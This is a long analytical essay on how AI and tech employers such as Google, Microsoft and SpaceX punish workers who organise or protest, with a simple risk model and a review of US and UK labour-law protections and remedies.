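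Google parted with both leaders of its ethical AI team. In late 2020, managers told one of them, Timnit Gebru, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She set conditions for complying and said that if Google did not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group of women and their allies, advising them to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing changed. In December, Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately, and objected to the email. Gebru said that Google had fired her, and Anway, writing for the labour law blog OnLabor, agrees. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored relevant work by others.

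Margaret Mitchell, who ran the team with Gebru, used a script to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying she had broken its conduct and security rules by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. People who want to prove mistreatment often have to copy company records, so strict security rules can make even preparing a complaint risky.

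Google's largest known round of dismissals over a protest followed sit-ins on 16 April 2024 against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. In Sunnyvale, California, more than a dozen employees went to an unlocked executive floor. A few taped a banner inside the empty office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, according to a judge's account in Legal Newsline. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and others later. The workers filed a charge with the NLRB that month, saying Google had dismissed or placed on leave about 50 people, according to Quartz's *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint*.

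Google said it had confirmed each person's part in the disruption, according to BW Businessworld. The workers replied that the protest had been peaceful and that Google had punished some people for only seeming to take part. Former employees then sued in California, arguing that federal law protected their protest because it was also against discrimination. In September 2025 a judge let their federal retaliation claim go ahead and dismissed some claims under state law, HR Dive reports. The ruling did not decide whether the firings were legal.

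Microsoft also dismissed staff who protested against its sales to the Israeli military. In April 2025 Ibtihal Aboussad interrupted a speech by the company's AI chief at its 50th anniversary event, and Vaniya Agrawal interrupted a later session with three of its past and present chief executives. Microsoft dismissed Aboussad, saying she could have raised her concerns privately with her manager. Agrawal had already announced that she would leave that week, and Microsoft ended her employment immediately. In May it dismissed Joe Lopez, who had interrupted another speech. In August it dismissed four more people after protesters camped on its campus and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft cited serious breaches of its policies. The protesters said they had tried internal channels first.

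These cases suggest that the form of a protest affects q more than its cause does. More than 600 people signed Google's letter against the Pentagon deal in April 2026, and nobody has reported dismissals over it. If a company sacks people for sit-ins and ignores petitions, cautious employees will choose petitions, which harm the company least.

### Labelling organisers as a risk

Labelling means calling organisers leakers, security risks, disruptive or political, so that punishing them looks like ordinary discipline. A lawsuit against Google by Skaf, a former employee of 15 years, contains a detailed example. Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026) excerpts a New York judge's summary of her allegations, which have not been tested at trial.

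On 12 October 2023, Google's forum moderators advised staff to avoid discussing events in Israel and Palestine. That December, Skaf reported a message that read "Israel will prevail". The moderators left it up, apparently because it predated the advice. Skaf then posted a Palestinian flag with the words "Palestine will prevail". The moderators removed her post as "disruptive" and temporarily banned her from the platform. They may have applied their cut-off date consistently, but only the Israeli slogan stayed up.

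In March 2024 Skaf asked on an internal forum whether Google should cancel Nimbus, and some colleagues accused her of supporting terrorists. An outside news site then published her name, workplace and internal profile picture. Google fired her the day after the April sit-ins, which she had helped to plan. In July 2026 the judge let part of her lawsuit proceed and dismissed the rest.

Netflix dismissed a leader of its transgender employees' group, who had helped organise a walkout in 2021, on suspicion of leaking figures to the press. Anway presumes the dismissal was retaliation. OpenAI gave a similar reason for dismissing three outspoken employees in October 2026.

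A label like "leaker" raises C. A rival lab might happily hire someone who signed a petition, but it will hesitate to hire someone whose last employer called them a security risk, because it has secrets of its own. The label can also reduce Δp by making colleagues reluctant to defend the person. However, colleagues who believe the label may lower their estimate of q, since they may conclude that they are safe as long as they follow the rules.

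Some employees are disruptive, and some do leak. In May 2026 the NLRB upheld Apple's dismissal of Ellen Shen, a software developer who had sent mass emails and Slack messages about her dispute with management. Apple had called her conduct disruptive. Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Affirms Apple Is Clear of Ex-Developer’s Labor Law Charges* (2026) reports that the board treated her complaints as personal. Labour law therefore did not protect the messages.

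A British employment tribunal will have to decide a retaliation claim against Google by an unnamed Google DeepMind engineer. The engineer used forums, emails and flyers to criticise Google's work for the Israeli military, and helped to organise a petition to restore its pledge on weapons. Foxglove, a campaign group supporting the claim, says in *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) that human resources staff gave the engineer a strong impression that such messages were unwelcome. Google dismissed the engineer after more flyers and posters appeared. Foxglove dates this to October 2025, while Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* gives September.

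The engineer is claiming unfair dismissal, discrimination on grounds of belief and punishment for whistleblowing. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the account "does not accurately reflect the facts". The spokesperson added that Google would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions in line with its policies, but this assurance is limited because Google writes those policies.

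### Poor reviews, layoffs and buyouts

Companies can also punish people without dismissing them. Skaf alleges that her talks about a transfer that could have led to promotion stopped as soon as she complained about harassment. Reiber and colleagues cite cases of employers giving organisers harder and harder tasks to make them leave or to create grounds for dismissal.

Such penalties have a smaller cost to the employee (C) than dismissal but can have a much higher probability (q), because they cost the company little and are hard to prove as retaliation. Suppose a poor review costs an engineer $30,000 in bonus and shares, while dismissal costs $200,000. A one-in-four chance of the poor review is an expected loss of $7,500, and a one-in-fifty chance of dismissal is an expected loss of $4,000. The poor review is then the stronger deterrent, and it is much less likely to provoke a petition from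 colleagues.

Layoffs frighten organisers and bystanders alike, so their effect on organising is less obvious. An employee deciding whether to join should count only the extra risk that joining brings. If quiet staff have a 10% chance of losing their jobs in the next round and organisers have a 12% chance, joining adds two percentage points of risk. If layoffs seemed random, joining would add no risk, and organising might become more attractive because keeping quiet would no longer protect anyone.

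Staff rarely know how managers choose whom to lay off. One organiser told Sum and colleagues that after two rounds of layoffs at their company, people worried "that their name would be added to the next list". Another said that layoffs had targeted organising committees and had fallen disproportionately on Black and transgender staff. Several interviewees had lost their jobs, and some thought it was because they had organised. Some also saw sudden orders to return to the office as a way of getting people to leave, since many could not rearrange their lives in time. A company in financial trouble might make similar layoffs and issue similar orders for reasons unrelated to the union, and outsiders usually can't tell what the motive was.

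At one company in the study, management laid people off and then offered every remaining employee a buyout. Most accepted, including the last organisers, and the union dissolved. Many later doubted their decision because they were still unemployed or could not find a job that paid as well.

The formula has no term for buyouts, which pay employees to leave the company and, with it, the campaign. Buyouts also reduce Δp for those who stay, because they have fewer colleagues to act with. Organisers sometimes ask for buyouts themselves, as Google's staff did in 2025, because voluntary departures are kinder than layoffs. Staff who want both buyouts and a union need some organisers to turn the money down.

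### Closed forums and monitoring

Google employees' 2018 protests had spread through the company's unusually open internal forums. By the end of 2019, executives had ended the weekly meetings where any employee could question them, restricted access to internal documents, and told employees to avoid discussing politics, according to Fortune (2019). At a company in Sum and colleagues' study, management learned of a union drive and shut down the company's Slack workplace chat for several weeks. Layoffs were under way, and without Slack organisers could no longer see who still worked there. In May 2025, Microsoft employees found that the company was blocking internal emails containing words such as "Palestine" or "Gaza". Microsoft said it was trying to reduce mass emails about politics.

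Closing a forum reduces Δp because fewer people will hear of a petition, though signing one is no riskier than before. It also keeps staff from seeing one another's support. In Granovetter's threshold model, a person who would join after 50 others has to know that 50 have joined. Another organiser told Sum and colleagues that they had become more comfortable supporting the union after seeing coworkers do so on Slack.

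Reiber and colleagues call this tactic "spacing" and also found physical versions of it. Amazon used its monitoring systems to keep warehouse workers apart, and some employers used scheduling software to move union supporters to other shops. Most engineers could still meet for lunch, but for remote staff the employer's software is often the only place to meet colleagues.

Employers can also leave a forum open and watch it. The allegations in a 2019 NLRB case against Google, *Google, LLC an Alphabet Inc., a single employer*, were interrogation and surveillance. The case was settled, so no judge decided whether they were true. An engineer told Sum and colleagues about a company database of keystrokes, mouse movements and open applications, in which managers could look up everyone who had typed "union", but did not say that managers had done so. If staff think managers might, the perceived q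 rises before anyone has taken a public step.

Amazon could target its anti-union effort without identifying individual organisers. Leaked documents from 2020 describe a "heatmap" that ranked shops at Whole Foods, which Amazon owns, by their risk of unionising. It combined staff turnover, calls to human resources, recorded safety violations and other data. Reiber and colleagues point out that Amazon could then focus on the shops most at risk before the workers there had organised. It could also improve conditions in those shops, which would lower V by removing the grievance, and reverse the improvements later. There is little public evidence of how accurate the heatmap was.

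Organisers respond by moving to private services such as Signal. This lowers q, but complicated security excludes colleagues who are less comfortable with technology. One organiser told Sum and colleagues about feeling less trusted because of the campaign's strict precautions.

### Consultants, investors and company sales

Between 2018 and 2020 Google ran a campaign called Project Vivian to discourage unions. Michael Pfyl, its director of employment law, described it as an effort to engage employees more positively and "convince them that unions suck". NLRB judge Paul Bogas quoted these words when he ordered Google to hand over documents about the project and its work with IRI Consultants. Vice reports that IRI is known for collecting information for employers on workers' personalities, finances, motivations and ethnicity.

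The documents also show that a Google lawyer proposed finding a "respected voice" to publish an article against unions in technology. IRI wrote a draft. Google said that it consults dozens of outside firms and had decided not to use these materials. Its spokesperson told CNN that the case was about employees breaching security rules and had nothing to do with unions, according to KRDO. The documents are evidence that Google wanted to prevent a union, but they do not by themselves establish why it dismissed anyone.

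Such a campaign reduces V by persuading staff that a union would be bad for them, and Δp by persuading them that it would lose. Companies are often entitled to make these arguments, and unions make their own, but an employer can reach everyone more easily. When Amazon warehouse workers in Bessemer, Alabama, tried to organise in 2020, the company put up large screens warning them against signing union cards. It also sent texts, emails and notifications through the app they used for work, so they could not easily switch the messages off. Workers voted against the union in 2021 and 2022.

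At start-ups, investors can give management an argument against unionising. One organiser told Sum and colleagues that their company's investment agreements required its leaders to declare that there was no union activity. When the union campaign became public, the investors withdrew funding and the company's valuation fell sharply. Management told staff that voting for the union would probably kill the company, and the union lost the vote. Many employees had a financial stake in the company, so those who believed the warning would have expected a union victory to leave them worse off. This account comes from one interviewee, and the investors might explain their decision differently.

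The sale of a company can undo a union that has already won. If a buyer acquires the company's shares, the employer is legally the same and the union normally keeps its position. But a buyer can instead purchase the company's assets and treat the staff as new hires. Four of Sum and colleagues' interviewees described unions that effectively dissolved after an acquisition. In one case, the new owner laid off most of the workforce without severance pay. If employees expect their company to be sold, V is lower because a victory may not last.

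### Subcontracting and replacement

A company that uses a subcontractor can decide how people work while maintaining that someone else employs them. This mainly reduces Δp, because a union may win its election and then find that the company paying for the work refuses to negotiate. Subcontracting can also raise q, because that company can end the subcontractor's contract without dismissing anyone itself.

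Google refused to bargain with the YouTube Music team in Austin, and its contract with Cognizant then ended. In April 2025 an appeals court decided that the contract's expiry had left nothing to bargain over. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Dodges Joint Employer Bargaining Order Via Court Test* (2025), the court cancelled both the NLRB's order to bargain and its finding that Google had been a joint employer, a finding that might have helped the union in other cases.

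Contractors who write and design Google's help pages through the outsourcing company Accenture did better, winning a union election in 2023. In December 2024 they became the first group within the Alphabet Workers Union to get a contract covering work in a Google office, according to NABET-CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*. Their agreement was with Accenture, however, and in April 2026 the NLRB ruled that Google had illegally refused to join talks on the next one, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) reports.

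Google says refusing to bargain was the only way to get a court to decide whether it is a joint employer of Accenture's employees. It also argues that it no longer sets their minimum pay and benefits, which had been an important reason for treating it as their employer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling*. The union told The Stand (2026) that Google still fully controls the work and is trying to evade accountability. Whatever Google's motive, the law gives a client a reason to stop guaranteeing minimum pay to its contractors' employees, because the guarantee can count as evidence that it employs them.

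The workers who rate Google's AI answers are in an even weaker position. In September 2025 WIRED reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi, had laid off more than 200 people who assessed and improved the output of Gemini and Google's AI search summaries. It had told at least one that the project was winding down. GlobalLogic's direct hires earned $28 to $32 an hour, while people doing the same work through its subcontractors earned $18 to $22. Some of the workers had begun to organise over pay with the Alphabet Workers Union, and GlobalLogic had then banned social chat channels during working hours.

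Two of the raters complained to the NLRB that the company had dismissed them for speaking up about pay and conditions. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the raters and were responsible for their working conditions. WIRED also saw internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train a system that could rate answers automatically. If so, the raters were helping to build a system that could replace them, which would reduce their leverage even if the company's reasons for building it had nothing to do with the union.

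Reiber and colleagues describe ways of using technology to cover for strikers, which they call "scabbing", after the insult for people who work during a strike. Boston University could use course materials that striking staff had stored in its teaching software. Amazon could send orders to other sites and hire drivers through its gig-work app, probably without the drivers knowing about the strike. AI companies likewise keep their researchers' code, notes and experimental results. Stored material like this lowers Δp for a strike, because managers lose less when the people who produced it stop working.

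### How often employers dismiss union supporters

There are no figures for retaliation at AI companies. The closest substitute is data on American union elections in all industries.

| What the researchers counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns in which the employer dismissed union supporters | 2001–2007 | 26% |
| Elections with a charge of illegal dismissal, narrow definition | Up to 2022 | 14% |
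| Elections with a charge of illegal dismissal, broad definition | Up to 2022 | 24% |
| The same in units of 50 or more staff | Up to 2022 | 19% (narrow), 30% (broad) |
| Union supporters whom employers illegally dismissed | 2005 | 1.8% |

The 26% figure comes from a study by John Schmitt and a colleague, which Common Dreams (2009) summarises. The newer election figures come from the Economic Policy Institute's *Illegal firings charges occur in up to a quarter of union elections*. The institute has close ties to unions, but it takes its counts of charges from NLRB records. Anyone can file a charge, and some charges fail. The data also miss drives that an employer stopped before a vote, as Labor Tribune points out, and those may include the harshest cases.

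The 1.8% figure is the closest to q, because it concerns a person rather than an election. *Dropping the Ax* (Schmitt and Zipperer, 2007) illustrates the method with data from 2000, when the NLRB recorded 1,224 cases in which it ordered an employer to offer people their jobs back. Schmitt and Zipperer assumed that 51% of these cases, or 624, arose from union drives. They also assumed that each involved 2.2 workers, for a total of 1,373 people. Dividing that total by the 100,815 votes for unions that year gives 1.4%. By 2005 the same method gave 1.8%.

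The result depends heavily on such assumptions. For 1980, one earlier researcher calculated that employers had dismissed one union supporter in 20, while two others calculated one in 63 from the same data. The method counts dismissals in drives that never reached a vote but leaves out those drives' supporters, which overstates the risk. It also leaves out cases that end in a settlement without an order, which understates the risk. It would not count Google's 2019 dismissals.

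Employers also target organisers. If organisers are 10% of a union's supporters and all the dismissals fall on them, an average dismissal risk of 1.8% becomes 18% for organisers and zero for everyone else. If dismissal costs a worker $200,000 (C), each organiser faces an expected loss of $36,000, compared with $3,600 per supporter if the risk were spread evenly. Other supporters may therefore be safer than they think, but the organisers they rely on to start a campaign are in real danger.

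These rates apply to union drives, and nobody has calculated one for petitions about military contracts. The official record is also becoming a less reliable guide to what employers do. The Center for American Progress found that the NLRB dismissed 34.7% of unions' charges against employers between January 2025 and April 2026, 14.2 percentage points more than in 2024. A measure based on the board's orders could therefore fall even if employers' behaviour didn't change.

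### Whether punishment works

Punishment has ended some campaigns. Musk's layoffs destroyed the union drive at Twitter, and the buyout ended the union in Sum and colleagues' study. Punishment can also wear a campaign down over years. Spiers told Vice that while she fought her case, everyone she had been excited to organise with gradually left Google.

Other campaigns began because of a punishment. One person interviewed by Sum and colleagues described the shock when managers fired a "beloved" colleague who had criticised management's decisions. Co-workers started asking how to protect themselves, and formed a union whose main demand was a fair disciplinary process. At Kickstarter, the dismissal of three organisers won over some undecided voters. Thousands of people signed a letter in support of Gebru, and when the Alphabet Workers Union went public a month after she left, its leaders cited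 her case. They had been planning the union for much longer, so her treatment probably helped it recruit members but did not create it.

In the formula, an unpopular dismissal raises D as well as q. Colleagues who had no strong view about the original dispute may be angry enough about the dismissal to accept more risk. This is most likely when they know and like the dismissed person and don't believe the company's reason, which is why labelling is useful to an employer.

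A company can also punish protesters and later grant part of what they wanted. In September 2025, weeks after its last dismissals, Microsoft stopped supplying some cloud and AI services to a unit of the Israeli military. The Guardian had reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that reporting prompted the company's review. Employees' protests had kept attention on the subject, though how much they influenced the decision is unknown. Microsoft did not rehire the employees it had dismissed, so their colleagues could reasonably have concluded that protests work but that leaders risk losing their jobs.

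The known cases can't be used to calculate a success rate, because campaigns that die early seldom make the news. Suppose that 100 companies each dismiss an organiser, and the campaign grows at ten of them but collapses or carries on much as before at the other 90. If reporters hear about all ten that grew but only ten of the others, dismissals will seem to backfire half the time, when they actually backfire one time in ten. Interviews with organisers have a similar bias, since people who gave up after a first warning are less likely to answer a request for "tech worker-organisers".

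Employers also choose when to punish. If they mostly punish campaigns that are already strong, those campaigns may do better than average even though the punishment hurt them. To measure the effect, researchers would need to list campaigns from their first meetings onwards, including those that never became public, and compare campaigns of similar strength. Organisers have good reason to keep such lists secret. IBEW reports that even for formal union elections, the NLRB does not link its records of charges to its records of votes, and researchers had to match them before they could publish any rate.

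## What the law protects

American labour law protects employees who act together over their own working conditions, with or without a union, but it may not protect those who object to one of their employer's customers. British law gives the most help to employees who organise through a union. Both countries have separate rules for individuals who report a danger.

### Acting together in the United States

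The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives employees the right to form unions, to bargain collectively and to take part in other "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". An employer that dismisses or disciplines someone for protected concerted activity commits an unfair labour practice.

An act is concerted if employees do it together, or if one of them speaks for others or tries to get them to act. A private complaint about one's own bonus normally doesn't count. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that a company broke the law when it fired seven workers for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop in Baltimore. The law protected them even though they had no union and had made no formal demand before leaving.

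The leading case on "mutual aid or protection" is *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978). Workers at a paper-products factory in Texas wanted to hand out a union newsletter on their own time. The newsletter criticised the president for vetoing a minimum-wage increase and urged readers to oppose an anti-union clause in the state constitution. The employer objected that it controlled neither matter. The Supreme Court sided with the workers because employees can try to improve their position through politics as well as bargaining. It added that the Act does not cover causes too weakly connected to employees' interests, but did not say exactly where the limit lies.

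The National Labor Relations Act clearly covers a petition about pay, but it may not cover a petition about a customer or a warning about public safety. In a 2004 case, nursing home employees had called a state hotline about the heat in their building. The NLRB held that the Act did not protect them because they had acted for the residents' sake and not their own. An AI researcher who warns that a model endangers the public could be unprotected for the same reason.

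Officials have disagreed about whether the law protects protests against an employer's customers. The NLRB's general counsel, who decides which cases the agency prosecutes, at first rejected the claims of the Google engineers who had campaigned against work for the border agency, saying that the Act did not protect their protest (Common Dreams, 2020). Tech Newsday's *Google 'arguably violated' Law By Firing Workers, Says NLRB* (2021) reports that the acting general counsel under the next president thought Google had "arguably violated" the law, although neither the facts nor the statute had changed. The settlement did not resolve the question.

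Staff can argue that what they build is a basic condition of their work. An employer can reply that dropping a customer would not change their pay or hours and would benefit only people outside the company. Whichever argument is right, asking for a right to transfer off a military project is safer than asking the company to cancel the project, because a transfer concerns the staff's own duties.

The workers Google fired after the April 2024 sit-ins seem to have worded their charge with this in mind. They called the protest "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work", according to Data Center Knowledge's *Fired Google Workers Who Protested Israel Deal File Complaint With Labor Board*.

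A link to working conditions may still not be enough to protect an employee's protest. In 2024 the NLRB ruled against Home Depot over a shop worker in Minnesota who lost their job after refusing to remove a "Black Lives Matter" slogan from their uniform. Staff at the shop had complained about racism, which connected the slogan to their work. In November 2025 an appeals court set the ruling aside because the board had "improperly evaluated" the company's reasons for banning political slogans on uniforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sides With Home Depot Over NLRB in BLM Dispute* (2025). The decision may matter less to engineers, because customers rarely see what they wear or post internally.

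### Methods that lose protection

Employees with a lawful aim can still lose protection because of how they pursue it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that a metals company could dismiss strikers who had seized its buildings. The NLRB has since tolerated some short, peaceful stoppages on an employer's premises, depending on how long they last and whether they obstruct other people. Google described conduct of the unprotected kind when it explained the 2024 dismissals. A spokesperson said the protesters had been "disrupting and occupying work spaces" and had made colleagues feel unsafe, HR Dive reports.

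Refusing a single task is risky too. Employees can strike over working conditions, but the NLRB has long held that they can't stay at work on full pay and choose which duties to perform. The nine Google engineers who refused to build the air gap in 2018 therefore probably had little legal protection, whatever a court might have thought of their aim.

Employees can also lose their protection by publicly criticising their employer's product. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of technicians at a North Carolina television station for disloyalty. During a dispute over their contract, they had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programmes but didn't mention the dispute. Staff who tell a reporter that their company's model is unsafe would have a stronger claim to protection if they tied the criticism to a dispute about their own work.

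### Supervisors and contractors

The Act does not cover supervisors, who use their own judgement to hire, dismiss, promote, discipline or assign work to others, or whose recommendations on such matters carry real weight. Whether someone is a supervisor depends on their duties rather than their job title. A "lead" who only reviews colleagues' code is probably covered, but one who decides their performance ratings may not be. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who help set company policy.

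This matters at AI companies because many senior researchers run teams. Directors and vice-presidents at Google signed an April 2026 letter against classified military work. Google could probably have lawfully dismissed them for signing even if the letter had been about pay. Staff with the most leverage may therefore have the least legal protection and have to rely on being hard to replace.

The Act also excludes self-employed contractors. An employer can't exclude people merely by calling them contractors, because the NLRB looks at the actual relationship, including who controls the work and whether the worker has a real chance to run a business. A dismissed data labeller who took tasks from an online platform may have to win the argument that they were an employee before anyone considers whether the dismissal was legal. Employees of an outsourcing company are covered, but their rights are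 mainly against that company, not the AI developer that pays it.

### From a charge to a remedy

An employee has six months from a dismissal to file a charge at an NLRB regional office. Filing is free and does not require a lawyer. Agency staff take statements, and the regional director decides whether the charge has merit, typically within 7 to 14 weeks, according to the NLRB's *Investigate Charges*. More than half of all charges are withdrawn or dismissed, according to the NLRB's *Unfair Labor Practice Charges Filed Each Year*.

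If the director finds merit, the agency first tries to arrange a settlement. More than 90% of such cases settle, according to the NLRB's *Facilitate settlements*. In the rest, the agency issues a complaint and its lawyers argue the case before an administrative law judge. The losing side can appeal to the board's members in Washington and then to a federal court. The board also needs a court to enforce its order if an employer ignores it.

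If the regional director dismisses an employee's charge, the employee has two weeks to appeal to the general counsel's office. No court can review the result, and employees can't sue under the Act themselves. A general counsel who thinks the Act doesn't cover a case can therefore end it before any judge has seen it, which is why the change of president mattered so much to the Google engineers.

The process can take far longer than the typical figures suggest. In 2022 eight engineers at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, helped write and circulate an open letter that called his public behaviour an embarrassment and asked the company to reaffirm its harassment policies. SpaceX dismissed them, and they filed charges that November. The NLRB issued its complaint in January 2024, more than 13 months later. The National Mediation Board's *53 NMB No. 8* (2026) records that SpaceX sued the next day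 to stop the case on constitutional grounds. A federal appeals court then suspended the hearing due in March.

SpaceX also argued that it was covered by the Railway Labor Act, a separate law for railways and airlines. The NLRB's leaders under President Biden rejected this, but after Donald Trump returned to office the agency asked the National Mediation Board, which administers that law, for an opinion. The engineers said that SpaceX, unlike an airline, chose its customers, and that Congress had never extended the law to space travel. In January 2026 the board agreed with SpaceX, reasoning that rockets pass through the same airspace as aeroplanes and that the company advertises its launches to anyone who can pay.

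The NLRB dropped its case against SpaceX on 9 February 2026 and signalled that it would avoid future cases against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX* (2026). More than three years after filing, the engineers had no remedy from the agency and no decision on whether their dismissal was lawful.

The sit-in case has also been slow. The NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024) lists a charge of retaliation for concerted activity, filed in New York on 29 April 2024. The charge, very probably the protesters', was still open in May 2026.

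### Why back pay deters so little

An employer that loses such a case has to offer the employee their job back, pay the wages they lost and post a notice promising to obey the law. The NLRB can't impose a fine, and it deducts from the back pay whatever the employee earned elsewhere or could have earned by making a reasonable effort to find work.

Suppose a company dismisses an engineer who earns $300,000 a year. The engineer is out of work for six months, then finds a job at $280,000, and the NLRB rules against the company three years after the dismissal. Leaving aside interest and shares, the company owes $150,000 for the first six months and $20,000 a year for the remaining two and a half years, a total of $200,000. If the engineer had found a job at the same pay straight away, the company would owe nothing.

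Now suppose that a dismissed organiser has a one-in-four chance of getting the full $200,000 in back pay. The company's expected cost is $50,000, plus legal fees. If the dismissal ends a campaign that would have cost it $1 million, the company saves money by breaking the law. To remove that incentive at those odds, the total penalty would have to be $4 million, which means a $3.8 million fine on top of the back pay. These figures are invented, but the result follows from the rules, because back pay compensates the employee for lost wages, and an engineer who quickly finds another job loses very little.

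Reinstatement could help a campaign more than back pay, but only if it happens quickly. The NLRB can ask a federal court to reinstate a worker while the case continues. The Supreme Court made such orders harder to obtain in 2024, in a case about seven dismissed Starbucks workers in Memphis. The agency must now meet the same test as anyone else who asks for an injunction.

### The labour board in 2026

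The National Labor Relations Board, which decides appeals, has up to five members and needs three to issue decisions. President Trump removed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, leaving two members. The board could issue almost no decisions until the Senate confirmed new members in December.

Wilcox argued that the law lets a president remove a labour board member only for neglect of duty or misconduct. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down a similar rule for the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The court did not rule on the board, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes rules like the board's as being on "precarious legal footing". Proskauer, a law firm that represents employers, expects that each new administration could replace the whole board at once. A case that takes three years might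 then begin under one reading of the law and end under another.

Employers have also used the removal rules to try to stop cases. In August 2025 the appeals court that covers Texas upheld orders halting the proceedings against SpaceX, because it thought the protections from removal for board members and the agency's judges were probably unconstitutional. Proskauer reported in February 2026 that Amazon and a nursing home company had made similar arguments in other courts, which let the labour cases continue in the meantime. If presidents can now dismiss board members freely, employers can no longer object to the board members' protections. *Slaughter* did not settle whether presidents can also remove the judges, so employers can still object to the judges' protections. They can also still argue that one agency should not be both prosecutor and judge.

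The board's majority has also changed. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, and by custom the board overturns its precedents only with three votes. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicted that the board would reconsider union-friendly decisions from the Biden years. Later that month the general counsel listed 13 precedents she wanted the board to revisit, according to Law360's *NLRB Top Cop Announces 13 Precedents She Hopes To Shift*.

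The agency's shortage of staff may matter more than its majority to someone who has just lost a job. New charges now wait on an unassigned list until the employee sends a timeline, a list of witnesses and other evidence, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The agency can dismiss a charge if this evidence does not arrive within two weeks. Boyle (2026) argues in *Trump’s NLRB Doesn’t Want to Investigate Worker Complaints* that the agency's leaders know they have too few staff but would rather change the rules than ask for more. Law360's *NLRB Closes Memphis Subregional Office* reports that the agency closed its Memphis office in October to save money.

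Dismissals of charges rose by 49% in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The NLRB Announced a Backlog Victory and Left Out the Dismissals* (2026). Some of the rise may come from clearing old cases or weaker charges. But a two-week deadline is likely to defeat some good claims, particularly at a company that cuts off a fired employee's email the same day.

### Britain's recognition procedure and recent changes

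Britain's statutory recognition procedure, which the unions at Google DeepMind are using, applies to employers with at least 21 workers. A union can apply if at least 10% of the bargaining unit are members, and it normally needs a majority of the votes cast in a ballot to win recognition. If most of the unit are already members, the Central Arbitration Committee can order recognition without a ballot, although it may still hold one in the interests of good industrial relations. Either way, the employer only has to bargain over pay, hours and holiday.

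The Employment Rights Act 2025 became law that December and takes effect in stages:

- **18 February 2026:** Unions must give employers 10 days' notice of a strike instead of 14, and a successful strike ballot lasts for 12 months instead of six. Dismissing someone for taking part in a lawful official strike is now unfair however long it lasts. Strikers had previously been sure of this protection for only 12 weeks.
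- **6 April 2026:** The simple-majority rule for recognition ballots took effect, and ministers gained a power to lower the 10% membership requirement to as little as 2%.
- **30 October 2026:** Unions gained a right of access to workplaces.
- **1 January 2027:** Employees are due to gain ordinary protection from unfair dismissal after six months in a job instead of two years. The limit on compensation, currently a year's pay or about £120,000, whichever is lower, is due to go as well.

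The access right helps unions reach people who have never met an organiser. Employers that keep refusing entry can be fined up to £500,000, according to Stan. On 2 November, three days after the right took effect, Google and the union Prospect announced an agreement covering Google's British staff of more than 7,000. Prospect can contact them in person and online, and hold sessions in Google's offices about joining a union. It hopes to recruit enough members to seek recognition and win a say over pay, flexible working and how the company introduces AI.

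Google said it signed its access agreement with Prospect "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation" (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). It could easily afford the fine, so it may have cared more about avoiding a public breach of the law. Meta had made a similar agreement for its 5,000 British employees in September, before the law required it, according to Telecompaper's *Meta reaches voluntary access agreement with UK trade union*. Prospect's agreement with Google doesn't bring recognition any closer unless people join the union. If the unions at DeepMind win recognition first, Prospect will probably have to leave the workers they represent out of any application of its own.

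### Dismissal in Britain

A British employer can't lawfully dismiss someone for joining a union or for taking part in its activities at an appropriate time, such as outside working hours. This protection starts on the first day of a job. Within seven days of the dismissal, the employee can also ask an employment tribunal to continue their pay until the full hearing, if they can show that they are likely to win. American employees have no comparable right of their own. A British tribunal can order an employer to take someone back, but an employer that refuses only has to pay more compensation.

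British law has no general equivalent of protected concerted activity. In *Chant v Aquaboats* (1978), a boatbuilder dismissed a union member who had organised a petition about unsafe machinery. The union's office had looked over the petition, but the appeal tribunal held that it was not a union activity, because being organised by a union member was not enough to make it one. Parliament has since added specific protection for people who raise dangers at work, but the distinction still matters for petitions about other subjects. Google DeepMind staff who want to petition about a military contract would be safer if their union formally adopted the petition.

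Employees can also claim discrimination if an employer punishes them for a serious philosophical belief. In 2024 a tribunal ruled that a Bristol University professor's anti-Zionist beliefs qualified, and the engineer suing Google for dismissing them is partly making this kind of claim. Opposition to all military work might qualify too. But an employer can still discipline someone for expressing a protected belief in an objectionable way, if the punishment is proportionate. Employees with the same belief could therefore get different results depending on whether they handed out flyers, sent mass emails or interrupted a meeting.

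Works councils, which are common in continental Europe, give staff a voice without a union. In Germany, employees at any workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect one. Management needs the council's consent on matters such as working hours and software that monitors employees, and can dismiss council members only in narrow circumstances. It must also tell the council about plans to use AI at work. The council can't veto a product or a customer. It could therefore do more than a British union to limit how an AI company monitors its staff, but little more to stop the company from supplying an army. Britain has a weaker version, under which 2% of the workforce (and at least 15 people) can ask an employer with 50 or more employees to set up arrangements for informing and consulting staff.

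### Reporting a danger

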